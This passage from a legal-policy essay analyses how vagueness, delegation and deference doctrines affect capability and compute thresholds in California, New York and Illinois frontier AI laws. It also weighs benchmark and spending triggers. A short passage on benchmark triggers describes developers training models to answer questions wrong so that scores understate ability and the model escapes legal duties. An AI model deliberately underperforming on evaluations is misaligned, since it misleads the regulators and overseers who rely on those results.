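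Individual notice would do much less to prevent arbitrary enforcement. The NSA could designate one company's model for breaking into 41 networks and overlook a rival's that broke into 45, and neither company would know they had been treated differently. The ruling in *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2014) would provide some protection. President Obama had ordered a Chinese-owned company to give up wind farm projects near a naval site in Oregon. A federal appeals court held that the company was entitled to notice, to the unclassified evidence against it and to a chance to respond, even though national security was at stake.

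*Ralls* did not give the company a right to classified evidence. A developer in the same position might learn that its model had failed without learning why, and would have to hope that a judge could examine the results in private. The government has a sound reason to keep the exercises secret, because developers could train their models to do badly on exercises they had seen. That doesn't justify withholding the passing score or a general description of the tasks. Bar examiners publish both while keeping future questions secret.

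## State AI laws and state courts

State statutes impose the main binding duties on frontier AI developers, so most disputes over the wording of capability thresholds will involve state law. The vagueness rule binds the states through the Fourteenth Amendment, but the federal limits on delegation and deference do not apply to state laws.

The Supreme Court has accepted since *Dreyer v. Illinois* (1902) that states may divide power among their own branches as they choose. Ballotpedia notes that *Loper Bright* did not affect state deference rules, although some states have since limited deference by statute.

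This split also affects where a developer can sue. Under *Pennhurst State School & Hospital v. Halderman* (1984), a federal court generally cannot order state officials to follow state law. A developer could therefore challenge a New York regulation as vague in federal court, but would have to go to state court to argue that the regulation exceeded the agency's powers.

### California

California's delegation rule comes from *Kugler v. Yocum* (1968), which concerned a proposed ballot measure guaranteeing Alhambra's firefighters at least the average of what the city and county of Los Angeles paid theirs. Alhambra argued that the measure would let outsiders set its wages. The California Supreme Court disagreed, holding that a legislature must resolve the "truly fundamental issues" itself and provide some way of ensuring that others carry out its policy properly. The measure resolved the fundamental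 issue by choosing parity with Los Angeles, and Los Angeles's own interest in not overpaying its firefighters served as the safeguard.

*Kugler* puts more weight on safeguards than the federal test does. A loosely worded delegation can survive in California if a safeguard, such as a hearing or a second body's approval, limits how the power is used. The court is fairly lenient in practice. In *Gerawan Farming v. Agricultural Labor Relations Board* (2017), it upheld a law that let a state board impose a farm labor contract on terms drawn up by a mediator.

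California's SB 1047 would probably have passed this test. It would have let a state agency reset the compute thresholds, but only with the approval of a new Board of Frontier Models, and the legislature had already chosen which harms the bill covered.

An early version of SB 53 delegated authority even more carefully. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a July hearing, the attorney general could have redefined "large developer" by regulation from 2027, and the threshold of 10^26 operations would have applied until then. The definition would have had to target well-resourced developers at the frontier. An attorney general who concluded that smaller or less advanced developers could also create substantial catastrophic risk would have had to send the legislature a proposal rather than add them to the definition.

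That power seems valid under *Kugler*, and nothing suggests that legislators removed it for constitutional reasons. In its September analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the removal among several changes meant to address opponents' concerns. Other changes cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and dropped independent audits.

The enacted law instead has the California Department of Technology recommend changes to the legislature. According to the text on its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, the department must follow any definition in federal law or regulation, as far as that is consistent with the state act's purposes. It accepted public comments until June 1, 2026, and its first report is due on January 1, 2027. The state's official log, California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions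 Code*, showed no report filed as of August 2026.

California's deference rule comes from *Yamaha Corporation of America v. State Board of Equalization* (1998). The state tax board had demanded tax on musical instruments that Yamaha gave away for publicity, relying on a published summary of its own lawyers' advice. A lower court treated the summary as binding, and the California Supreme Court held that this was a mistake. The court said that regulations an agency makes under lawmaking power granted by the legislature "bind this and other courts as firmly as statutes themselves", as quoted in the Pacific Legal Foundation's *State Deference Map*. An agency's interpretation of a statute can only persuade, and how much weight it gets depends on the circumstances.

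The California Supreme Court applied the same approach in *Center for Biological Diversity, Inc. v. Public Utilities Commission* (2025). The legislature had told the Public Utilities Commission to base payments for rooftop solar power on its "costs and benefits". The Commission cut the payments, and environmental groups objected that it had left out benefits to society as a whole. A lower court upheld the Commission because its reading bore a "reasonable relation" to the statute. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed and told the lower court to judge the statute's meaning for itself. The opinion describes an agency's reading as "one among several tools available to the court", as quoted in Gibson Dunn's *California Supreme Court Rejects “Uniquely Deferential” Standard* (2025).

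California judges will therefore read SB 53 much as federal judges read a federal statute after *Loper Bright*. No state official can adopt a binding definition of "expert-level assistance". If the attorney general sued a developer over that phrase, the court would give the state's reading only as much weight as its reasoning deserved.

The compute threshold needs interpretation too. Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, asks whether the original training counts toward the total when a company fine-tunes someone else's open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download). If it does, Airbnb might become a frontier developer by adapting a large Chinese model for customer service. Curl wants the Department of Technology to settle such questions and writes that it "can update" the definition, but the statute only lets the department recommend an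 update.

Informal guidance might not solve the problem either. In *Tidewater Marine Western v. Bradshaw* (1996), the California Supreme Court refused to give effect to an agency's written enforcement policy because it was a general rule that the agency had adopted without the required public notice and comment. An attorney general who published a general test for "expert-level" could face the same objection.

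By avoiding delegation, California gave up the easiest way to fix vague wording. In *Hoffman Estates*, the Supreme Court treated officials' ability to narrow the ordinance by regulation as a point in the village's favor. In California, only the legislature or a court can authoritatively narrow "expert-level assistance". Keeping the power that lawmakers removed from SB 53 wouldn't have helped, because it concerned which developers the law covers, not what counts as a catastrophic risk.

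So far California has mostly built ways to receive information. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a portal where developers and the public can report critical safety incidents and large developers can submit summaries of risk from internal use. The page repeats the statute's terms without explaining how to apply them.

### New York

New York's amended RAISE Act lets an office in the Department of Financial Services make rules to implement the law. The main limit on that power is *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987).

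The state's Public Health Council had banned smoking in many indoor public places, relying on a statute that let it deal with any matter affecting public health. The New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, did not strike down that broad statute. It struck down the regulations, for four reasons taken together:

- The Council had balanced health against economic interests, with exemptions for bars and small restaurants that had no basis in health.
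- It had written a whole policy from scratch instead of filling in details.
- The legislature had repeatedly tried and failed to agree on a smoking law.
- The rules did not draw on any special expertise in health.

An agency rule can fail this test even if it sets a precise number. In 2014 the same court struck down New York City's ban on serving sugary drinks in cups larger than 16 ounces. It was clear which cups the rule covered, but the city's Board of Health had made a policy choice that belonged to elected legislators.

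The RAISE Act gives the new office much more direction than the Council had. Under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, a rule explaining which specialists count as experts, and how to compare a model's advice with theirs, would fill in details of a policy the legislature has already chosen. The strongest objection would be that the department lacks expertise, since it usually supervises banks and insurers. The department could answer much of this objection by hiring people who test models and by explaining the evidence for its rule.

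A rule that set the same capability threshold for every company would be riskier. The statute requires frameworks to describe the thresholds "used by the large frontier developer", which suggests that the developer chooses them. The office would have even more trouble defending a ban on releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk. The legislature repealed such a ban, which was in the original RAISE Act, and under *Boreali* a court would be very suspicious of an agency that restored a policy lawmakers had just removed.

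The rulemaking section also provides that the office "may consider additional reporting or publication requirements" if they would promote safety and transparency. A court would probably let the office impose such requirements, for example a follow-up report after a safety incident. A developer could argue that considering a requirement is different from imposing one, but the sentence follows a grant of power to adopt rules and would have little purpose if the office could only consider new requirements.

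If a rule falls within the office's authority, New York courts will generally defer to the office on questions that depend on knowledge of an industry's practices or on evaluating factual data, but will give it little or no deference on what the legislature's words mean. The Court of Appeals drew this distinction in *Kurcsics v. Merchants Mutual Insurance Company* (1980), where it rejected the state insurance superintendent's reading of a benefits statute because the question was simply what the statute meant.

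"Expert-level assistance" would probably count as a technical term, because applying it involves comparing model outputs with specialists' advice. Whether a model "evades the control" of a user by refusing to write malware looks like an ordinary question of meaning, so courts would probably defer less to the office if it gave that phrase a surprising reading.

The office would also do better to adopt a formal rule than to publish a memo. Thomson Reuters' *States retreat from judicial deference creates leverage in tax disputes* describes a 2024 case in which a New York administrative law judge declined to follow a tax department memo that directly addressed the dispute. The judge called the memo "advisory in nature" and read the statute independently.

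The Reason Foundation's *New York's RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* objected to the authority that the act's earlier version gave state officials. The amended act partly addresses that concern because the office cannot change the compute and revenue figures itself. It can only recommend changes, in annual reports that begin on January 1, 2028. The office does not appear to have proposed any rules yet.

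### Illinois

In *Stofer v. Motor Vehicle Casualty Company* (1977), the Illinois Supreme Court considered a fire insurance policy that gave customers 12 months to sue. The state's insurance director had written that deadline into a standard policy for the whole industry, and a customer argued that the legislature could not delegate that choice. The court upheld the delegation. It held that the legislature must identify clearly enough which people and activities an agency may regulate, what harm the agency should prevent, and what general means it may use.

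This test would allow a much stronger AI agency than the one Illinois created. To prevent weapons attacks that kill more than 50 people, a statute could let an agency set and update a capability threshold for developers of foundation models and require tests and security measures. That statute would identify all three things the test requires, even though the agency would decide exactly which developers were covered.

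Illinois chose not to do this. The bill as amended in one chamber, published by the Illinois General Assembly, gives the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security no general rulemaking power. The agency sets the form of developers' disclosure statements, runs the reporting system and recommends changes to the law. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes similar duties in the signed act.

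| Power | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the compute or revenue figures | Legislature | Legislature | Legislature |
| Recommend changes | Department of Technology, annually, first report due by January 1, 2027 | Department of Financial Services office, annually from 2028 | Emergency management agency, annually from 2029 |
| Make general rules to implement the law | No agency | Department of Financial Services office | No agency |
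| Designate federal standards that developers may follow instead | Office of Emergency Services, for incident reports | Department of Financial Services office, for incident reports | Emergency management agency, for the act's requirements more broadly |

Illinois courts are unusually deferential to agencies. According to the Pacific Legal Foundation, they give an agency's reading of a statute "substantial weight and deference". If the statute is ambiguous, a reasonable and long-standing reading can be almost as persuasive as an earlier court ruling, as long as the agency adopted it early and kept to it and the legislature accepted it.

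The emergency agency may have little opportunity to benefit from deference, partly because the law is too new for it to have a long-standing reading. The agency also receives reports, but only the attorney general can sue for the main penalties, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. If the two disagreed about what "expert-level assistance" means, a court would first have to decide whose reading deserved deference.

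Independent auditors will also interpret the Illinois law. A large developer faces a penalty if it fails to hire an auditor, but an auditor's report of a violation does not automatically lead to one. The attorney general still has to sue and prove the case, so a challenge based on delegation to private parties would probably fail. The bill also prohibits auditors and developers from having a financial interest in each other, and payment may not depend on the audit's results.

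### States that have abolished deference

In the latest count, ALEC's *Judicial Deference Reformed* (2026) found that 22 states had ended deference by constitutional amendment, statute or court ruling, according to Broadband Breakfast's *ALEC Report Finds 22 States Have Ended Chevron Deference* (2026). ALEC, the American Legislative Exchange Council, supports ending deference. South Carolina was the most recent state to do so, in June 2026.

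An older official count is lower. The Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Briefing Book 2026* (2026), using a map from September 2025, puts 15 states in its "no deference" group, 22 in a group whose courts defer more, and the other 13 in between. Alabama and Georgia abolished deference by statute in spring 2026, which explains part of the difference. The rest may come from how states are classified, because courts often say they give an agency's reading "weight" or "respect" without explaining how much that affects their decisions.

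California, New York and Illinois do not appear to be among the states that have abolished deference. But other legislatures are considering similar AI laws, and they could adopt the same wording in states whose courts treat agency interpretations quite differently. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. Michigan courts give an agency's reading "respectful consideration" but are not bound by it, while Massachusetts courts generally accept a reasonable reading. A Massachusetts court could therefore uphold an agency definition of "expert-level assistance" that a Michigan court would reject.

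Arizona has gone further than most states in limiting deference to agencies. According to the Pacific Legal Foundation, its Supreme Court ruled in May 2026 that recent amendments require courts to decide questions of fact, as well as law, independently. An Arizona agency that ran a large trial of novices might therefore have to persuade a judge of every finding, whereas a federal agency with the same data could expect deference to its results under *Baltimore Gas*.

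### Holding companies to their own frameworks

In all three states, the attorney general can seek penalties from a large developer that violates its own frontier AI framework. The American Enterprise Institute considers mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

Requiring a frontier developer to publish its own standard and then follow it removes much of the fair-notice problem. Unlike the contractors in *Connally*, who had to work out which wage the law required, the developer knows which standard it has to meet.

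A company still has to know how specific its framework must be. New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it handles each topic, whereas the Illinois bill requires it to describe how it "approaches" each one. Both allow penalties for failing to publish a "compliant" document. A California legislative committee described that state's law as setting no particular standards for these disclosures. A company might therefore write only that it will apply "appropriate safeguards" to models with "significant biological capabilities". The attorney general could argue that this does not define a threshold, and the company could reply that the statute does not specify how exact a threshold must be. That dispute is about the state's wording, so the company could still raise a vagueness defense.

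If the framework is compliant but unclear, a court has to decide what the company promised. Courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it, but are reluctant to impose penalties under unclear rules. It is not obvious which principle should prevail when a company writes the rule and the state enforces it. The company would have a weak fair-notice argument because it chose the words. It would have a stronger argument about arbitrary enforcement, since an attorney general could read "significant" strictly for one company and loosely for another.

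Precise frameworks also expose companies to more liability. Two developers might run the same trial and each find that its model raises novices' success rate from 20 to 45 percent. The first has promised not to release a model that at least doubles novices' success, while the second has promised only to "weigh" the increase against the model's benefits. If both release their models, the first has clearly broken its promise, but the second may not have. A state that holds each company to its own framework could therefore more easily fine the one that made the clearer commitment.

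The first company could avoid this by revising its framework before release. New York and Illinois require it to publish and justify a material change within 30 days of making it. Customers and officials could then see that the company had weakened its threshold, but the laws do not expressly prohibit this. They also do not specify which version binds the company during those 30 days, when the published framework may differ from the one in use.

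The requirements for incident reports and public statements about catastrophic risk still depend on the state's wording, regardless of what is in the framework. The exception for reasonable statements made in good faith gives a developer some protection, but there is no such exception for failing to follow the framework.

New York's office could reduce the uncertainty with a rule that a framework is detailed enough only if it names the test, the comparison group and the result that would trigger extra safeguards. Each developer would still choose its own thresholds, so the rule would fit *Boreali* better than a uniform threshold would. In California and Illinois, the attorney general would have to persuade a court that the statute already requires that much detail.

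## Whether the doctrines push legislators toward numbers and named tests

Every frontier AI law in the United States decides whom it covers by counting operations and dollars. One explanation is that the courts left legislators little choice. It has three premises:

1. Abstract capability wording is at serious risk in court.
2. Numbers and named tests lower that risk.
3. Legislators draft with this in mind.

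Abstract wording carries some legal risk, and numbers reduce it, but not by enough to support the claim that the doctrines push legislators toward numbers. There is very little evidence that legislators chose numbers to reduce that risk.

### What a number protects against

Of the three doctrines, only vagueness is likely to invalidate capability wording itself. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that federal delegation law requires a number in *Consumers' Research*. Under *Loper Bright*, a judge who finds "substantially" unclear has to decide what it means, and the statute stays in force. Even a vagueness challenge is more likely to overturn a single fine in a borderline case than to strike down a whole law like SB 53.

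A compute threshold removes most of the vagueness risk from the trigger. Companies may still argue about which operations count, as the contractors in *Connally* argued about which wage to match, but a legislature can settle the question in the definition. The threshold does not reduce the vagueness risk for duties that depend on phrases such as "expert-level assistance".

Drafters who feared a vagueness ruling would presumably have first clarified the wording that carries the penalties. California's legislators gave figures for the size of the disaster but left "expert-level" undefined. They were most precise about which companies would bear the cost of complying.

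The dates also weaken the argument, at least for *Loper Bright*. President Biden's order adopted the 10^26 figure in October 2023, eight months before the ruling, and SB 1047 contained it by May 2024. The ruling also doesn't bind California courts when they interpret California statutes. The European Union uses a compute threshold too, though none of these American doctrines apply there. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* explains that the EU's AI Act presumes a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Legislators in both places may simply have wanted a figure that developers can estimate before training.

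For named tests there is no trend to explain. No frontier AI law in the United States uses one to decide whom it covers.

### Why California changed its bills

Amendments in the state Assembly removed SB 1047's capability clause. *Legal Considerations* does not mention vagueness and attributes the amendments to objections that the bill would stifle innovation.

The replacement text supports that account. If vagueness had been the only worry, legislators could have deleted the clause and kept the threshold of 10^26 operations, which was already clear. Instead they added a minimum cost of $100 million, based on average cloud prices "as reasonably assessed by the developer". This narrowed the trigger but made it slightly harder to apply, because a company now had to estimate a market price as well as count operations.

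The record on SB 53 is fuller. In its September analysis, California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed about a dozen amendments made "to address opposition concerns". One raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. Another removed an earlier version's coverage of foundation models below the compute threshold. A third folded the separate definition of "dangerous capabilities" into "catastrophic risk", as part of what the committee called "narrowing and refining" the definitions.

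Merging one definition into the other did little to reduce vagueness, because the enacted definition still depends on "expert-level assistance". Excluding models below 10^26 operations made coverage more certain. But it appears in a list of concessions that all reduce regulation, including lower penalties, no audits and weaker whistleblower protection.

The opponents' own arguments point the same way. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, in a joint letter that the committee printed, objected to the following:

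- The bill concentrated on large companies, although small ones such as China's DeepSeek can build powerful models.
- It did not make clear who is responsible when another company modifies a model.
- Reports to the state could expose trade secrets or security weaknesses.
- A company could owe $1 million for a paperwork error, with no period in which to correct it.

The letter came closest to a vagueness argument when it discussed whistleblowers. It called the phrase "specific and substantial danger" inherently subjective and asked for a "brightline threshold", but the groups did not say that the Constitution required a clearer standard. On the law's overall coverage, they asked for a focus on "model risk, not developer size", which would have made the law rely less on a number that is easy to check. That request may have been tactical, since asking for wider coverage is a respectable way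 to oppose a bill.

Supporters didn't raise the doctrines either. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, praised SB 53 for requiring disclosure instead of the previous year's "prescriptive technical mandates" and for sparing smaller companies. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, described its safety incidents as "carefully defined", but he presented this as a merit, not a legal necessity. The committee's analysis doesn't treat vagueness or delegation as a constitutional problem.

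Governor Newsom's veto of SB 1047 is even harder to fit into the theory, because he criticized the bill's numerical thresholds. He wrote that a law focused on "the most expensive and large-scale models" could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to a large system's most basic functions, regardless of whether the system was used in a high-risk setting. A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same compute threshold but much lighter duties, so the weight of the duties seems to have mattered more to him than the use of a numerical threshold.

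The legislature left open the possibility of adding capability triggers later. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the Department of Technology may recommend definitions that go beyond compute and revenue and include "criteria based on model capabilities". This suggests that legislators did not consider such criteria legally hopeless.

The absence of constitutional arguments from the public record doesn't prove that nobody considered them. The legislature's lawyers may have given advice in private, and a company that asks for clarity has no need to cite *Connally*. The best evidence for the theory comes from New York, where Governor Hochul complained that the original RAISE Act's obligations lacked "adequate specificity". But the amendments that followed did not replace the vague duties with numbers or tests, and the Act's trigger had been a number from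 the start.

Cost, the treatment of small developers and ease of compliance therefore explain the state laws better than the three doctrines do. Legal caution may have reinforced the choice, but nothing in the public record suggests that it was decisive.

### How Congress has responded to Loper Bright

The theory might fit Congress better, because *Loper Bright* directly affects how courts interpret federal statutes. But in December 2024 the Congressional Research Service reported "little data" on whether the ruling was changing how Congress drafts legislation.

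The nearest substitute it found was a 2024 study that compared state legislatures under different deference rules. The rules had almost no effect on how much the legislatures did. The small effects were mixed, with more statutory text and more definitions, but also more open delegations and more vague terms. The study warned that its results may not carry over to Congress, and that looking at all legislation together could hide effects on particular kinds of law.

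There is better evidence for the weaker claim that drafters pay attention to doctrine. *Congress in a Post-Chevron World* (Chafetz 2024), testimony given to a House committee a few weeks after *Chevron* was overruled, described a survey of congressional drafters. *Chevron* was the interpretive rule they knew best. They understood that an ambiguous phrase would give the agency power to interpret it, and when they didn't want that, they tried to write more specifically.

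*Loper Bright* won't necessarily lead legislators to write numbers into statutes. Drafters can no longer rely on ambiguity to empower an agency, but they can either settle the point in the statute or delegate it openly. Chafetz, a law professor at Georgetown, recommended open delegation, including deliberately broad words such as "harmful", "reasonable" and "appropriate". Legislators who followed that advice would use more abstract wording.

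The advice to use numbers comes mainly from *The Post-Chevron Working Group Report* (Schmitt 2025). Senator Eric Schmitt of Missouri chaired the group of twenty Republican senators, but the report gives only his views. In his drafting guide, he tells staff to make the trade-offs themselves by "assigning numeric values" and to avoid phrases such as "as defined by the Secretary". His model is a Clean Air Act provision on coke ovens, which bake coal for steelmaking. It allows leaks from at most 8 percent of doors, 1 percent of lids and 5 percent of offtakes (the pipes that carry gas away), and at most 16 seconds of visible emissions each time workers load an oven.

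Schmitt contrasts this with a provision that let the EPA regulate power plants if it found this "appropriate and necessary". But Congress added both provisions to the same section of the Clean Air Act in 1990, when *Chevron* was in force, so the deference rule can't explain why Congress was precise about one industry and gave the EPA discretion over the other.

Schmitt wants numbers in statutes because he wants agencies to have "nothing more than ministerial duties", meaning tasks that involve no real choice. This is a political aim. He does not claim that courts will strike down statutes without numbers, and he tells drafters to assume that every delegation would survive a nondelegation challenge. A senator who wanted a strong regulator for AI could read the same cases and draft statutes that leave the agency more discretion.

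Congress may also lack the means to follow his advice. The witnesses at the July 2024 hearing disagreed about much else, but all of them said that more specific drafting would need more and better staff. Chafetz doubted that even this would be enough. A legislature would have to know, for example, how many parts per billion of a pollutant are safe to breathe, and then revise the figure when the science changed. AI thresholds present the same difficulty, made worse by how quickly the technology changes.

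### The supercomputer limits

A clear number can quickly go out of date. The Clinton administration, for example, had to keep revising the American limits on supercomputer exports. Officials set these limits in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), which an exporter could calculate from a machine's design without judging what a foreign buyer might do with the machine.

For civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia, the limit rose from 7,000 MTOPS in 1996 to 190,000 in 2002, doubling about every 15 months on average, and the unit itself eventually became obsolete.

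Officials struggled to keep the MTOPS limit current even though they could update it by regulation. The threshold of 10^26 operations in the three state laws is more rigid because only the legislatures can change it. The expert group that Newsom convened after his veto had advised lawmakers to provide ways to update thresholds and also "to change the metrics altogether". California followed this advice only in part, because its Department of Technology can propose a new metric but can't adopt one.

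The MTOPS limit came to cover machines that nobody needed to control, and companies complained loudly. A threshold of 10^26 operations instead covers too little when developers learn to train powerful models with less compute, and the companies that escape it have no reason to complain.

### Claude models below 10^26 operations

This has already started to happen. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed on December 4 that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Many used "considerably less", according to a passage quoted in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. The post adds that Anthropic has since said the figure includes reinforcement learning and the other training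 after the initial run.

These models don't necessarily take Anthropic outside the state laws. SB 53 covers a developer that has trained, or started to train, even one foundation model above the threshold, and "most" allows for several such models. But many of the duties apply only to models above the threshold. A large developer's framework must cover its frontier models, and the developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new one. For incidents involving smaller models, the law only encourages a report. A covered company could therefore release one of the most capable models in the world and, if it falls below the threshold, have very few duties under the law for that model.

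Nobody outside the company can say with confidence which Claude models these are. The statute counts later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications toward the total. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations for the initial run and 1 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. The model is below the threshold at release. If the developer uses another 1.5 × 10^25 on updates over the following year, the total reaches 1.05 × 10^26 and the model becomes a frontier model. Anthropic may also count differently from the statute, for example when one model starts from the weights of another. Commenters on LessWrong have tried to sort the models by name, but they are guessing.

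Anthropic itself thinks the 10^26 threshold is too high. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that relying on that threshold alone can miss capable models and had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, outside the rules. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expects this change to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do. Many models already exceed 10^25, so keeping the law narrow would depend largely on restricting it to large developers.

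The disclosure also weakens a common argument for compute thresholds, that outsiders can verify them. McCandlish said that outsiders had generally overestimated Claude's training compute, and that laboratories keep such figures secret for competitive reasons. A regulator with access to a company's records could still check the total, but a journalist, rival or state official without that access apparently can't check it even roughly.

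Computation after training, which engineers call inference, is another gap in the thresholds. A developer can let a finished model reason for longer, or have it make many attempts at a problem and keep the best one. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that existing thresholds count training computation and attach no duty to inference. It estimates that a capability requiring 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in a single pass might need only 10^24 in one that uses inference heavily.

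*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) suggests that a law could keep the threshold of 10^26 and add a lower one, perhaps 10^24, for models whose later training lets them benefit from a lot of computation when they are used. This would cover more of the right models, but someone would have to decide how much benefit is enough, which is the kind of judgment the number was meant to avoid.

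### Naming a benchmark in the statute

A legislature could avoid relying on compute by writing a particular test into the law. For example, a statute could cover "any model that scores at least 90 percent on MMLU," a multiple-choice exam for language models on subjects such as law, medicine and history. That wording would look clear, but MMLU was useful for only a short time, so legislators should hesitate to name a test in a statute.

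Random guessing scores about 25 percent on the test. When researchers published it in 2020, the best model, GPT-3, scored 43.9 percent, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. GPT-4 reached 86.4 percent in 2023, Google announced 90.0 percent for Gemini Ultra that December, and GPT-4.1 reached 90.2 percent in 2025. Companies then stopped reporting their scores, presumably because the scores had stopped improving. About 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, so a model that hasn't seen the answer key can't score much above 93 percent.

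A trigger of 90 percent would have covered no models for a little over three years. It would then have covered successive leading models without distinguishing between them, and eventually cheap models that raise no special concern. A trigger of 95 percent would mostly have covered models that had memorized the answer key, including its errors.

Developers can also manipulate test scores. A company that wants to impress customers may train its model on questions similar to those in the test, which raises the score more than the underlying ability. If a high score brings legal duties, the same company has a reason to avoid them by training the model to answer some questions wrong, and the score would then understate the model's ability.

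Even honest companies could disagree about the result. Suppose the trigger is 75 percent on a named biology test with 200 questions. A model scores 68 percent when it answers immediately, 74 percent when it first reasons step by step, and 81 percent when it can also search the web. It scores 88 percent if the scorer counts the best of five attempts. A statute that names only the test and the score doesn't specify which of these results counts. The company would choose 74 percent, two questions short of the threshold, and might end up in court over whether the answer key was wrong on one of the questions.

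A careful drafter could specify the version of the test, the prompt, the tools, the number of attempts and the scoring. Each detail would make the trigger clearer but also date it sooner, since a prompt that suits today's models may hold back next year's. This problem is likely to get worse. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) finds that the abilities most relevant to automating AI research are becoming harder to measure as models improve.

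A measure of how well a model predicts text would avoid some of these difficulties. Researchers call the error in these predictions loss, and a lower loss generally means a more capable model. Loss is a number, and it reflects better algorithms as well as more compute. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories voluntarily adopt common limits based partly on loss and cross each limit only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. But loss describes the model before reinforcement learning, which adds much of its useful ability. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after the first stage of training, but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. A company close to the limit could, for example, put more effort into reinforcement learning, whose effects loss doesn't measure.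 A statute with penalties would give companies a stronger reason to do this than voluntary limits would.

### Regulating companies by size or spending

Legislators could instead regulate the companies most likely to build dangerous models. A law might cover every company that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development, regardless of what its models can do or how much compute each one uses.

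Such a trigger avoids several of the problems above. A company wouldn't fall outside the law by using a more efficient algorithm or by shifting from training to inference. It would know its status from its accounts before it started training. The law could also apply to everything the company does with AI, including models it uses internally and never releases. If SB 53 had worked this way, Kaplan's disclosure would not have affected which Claude models the law covered.

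California's expert group warned that company thresholds could miss small developers with powerful models, such as DeepSeek, and could cover huge companies from other industries that are only experimenting with AI. The warning is persuasive for revenue thresholds. A $500 million revenue threshold would miss a young laboratory that has no sales but spends $3 billion of its investors' money on models, and would cover a supermarket chain that has $50 billion in sales and spends $20 million on a customer service chatbot.

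A threshold based on AI spending gets both of them right. The group cautioned about "customary developer-level metrics" that ignore the particular features of the AI industry, and AI spending is hardly one of those. A spending threshold would still miss a small team that built a dangerous model cheaply, but so would a threshold of 10^26 operations. Legislators who care about that case would need a separate rule, since no measure of size will identify a small developer.

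Companies would dispute questions such as whether a $2 billion purchase of chips counts in the year of purchase or over the life of the chips, and how to divide an engineer's salary between AI and other work. Tax and securities lawyers regularly argue about similar questions, so a court would have plenty of precedents.

More basically, a spending threshold determines only who has to comply. A law can't sensibly require the same precautions for a company's spelling checker as for a model that can design pathogens, so its duties would still have to depend on what each model can do. The laboratory with $3 billion would know that the law applied to it, but would still have to work out whether its newest model gives expert-level help with a weapon.

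## Ways of drafting a capability threshold that can survive

Some duties in a frontier AI law will depend on what a model can do, whatever trigger the legislature chooses. Drafters can use several techniques to make that wording more likely to survive in court. Each has a drawback, and a technique that addresses one legal limit may not help with the others.

### A power to define the term

Congress can largely address *Loper Bright* by expressly authorizing an agency to define a vague phrase, but the statute must make clear which words the agency may define. Suppose a statute covers models that "substantially help untrained people build a biological weapon, as the Secretary defines by regulation". A developer could argue that the Secretary may define only "biological weapon", because that phrase comes just before the grant of power. Congress can avoid this problem by adding a separate sentence,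 such as "The Secretary shall define 'substantially help' and 'untrained people' by regulation."

Before *Loper Bright*, Bullock suggested that Congress could also restore *Chevron* for a single law by directing courts to accept a particular agency's reasonable reading of specified provisions. This might work, since *Loper Bright* rested on the Administrative Procedure Act, which Congress can override. But Justice Thomas thinks *Chevron* also violated the Constitution, and Congress can achieve nearly the same result with less risk by giving the agency ordinary power to define a term.

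The main drawback is delay. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, there was still no settled definition of a reportable incident. At that pace, an agency that began defining "frontier model" when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 would still not have finished.

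### Purposes, factors and provisional numbers

A statute that lets an agency define terms invites a nondelegation challenge unless it also guides how the agency defines them. A stated purpose can provide some of that guidance, but only if it is narrow. The U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill to set up a federal testing program, opens with a list of risks that runs from national security to "healthy labor and other markets". An agency could use that list to justify covering almost any model. A purpose of preventing attacks that could kill more than 50 people would exclude far more models.

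A statutory list of factors limits the agency further and helps judges check its work. But each factor is another possible ground for a lawsuit, because a developer can claim that the agency ignored it. If the list is closed, only Congress can respond to a danger nobody foresaw.

A provisional number gives developers a clear rule while the agency works on its definition. Executive Order 14110 included one, and the Commerce Department had not replaced it when President Trump revoked the order almost 15 months later. A provisional number can easily become permanent, because an agency that never replaces it avoids the work of writing a definition and a lawsuit over the result.

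Congress could discourage this by making the number fall automatically. If the threshold started at 10^26 operations and halved every year until the agency acted, it would be 1.25 × 10^25 after three years. Developers would then have a reason to want a proper definition, and meanwhile the number would roughly follow algorithmic progress.

### Naming the model before any duty begins

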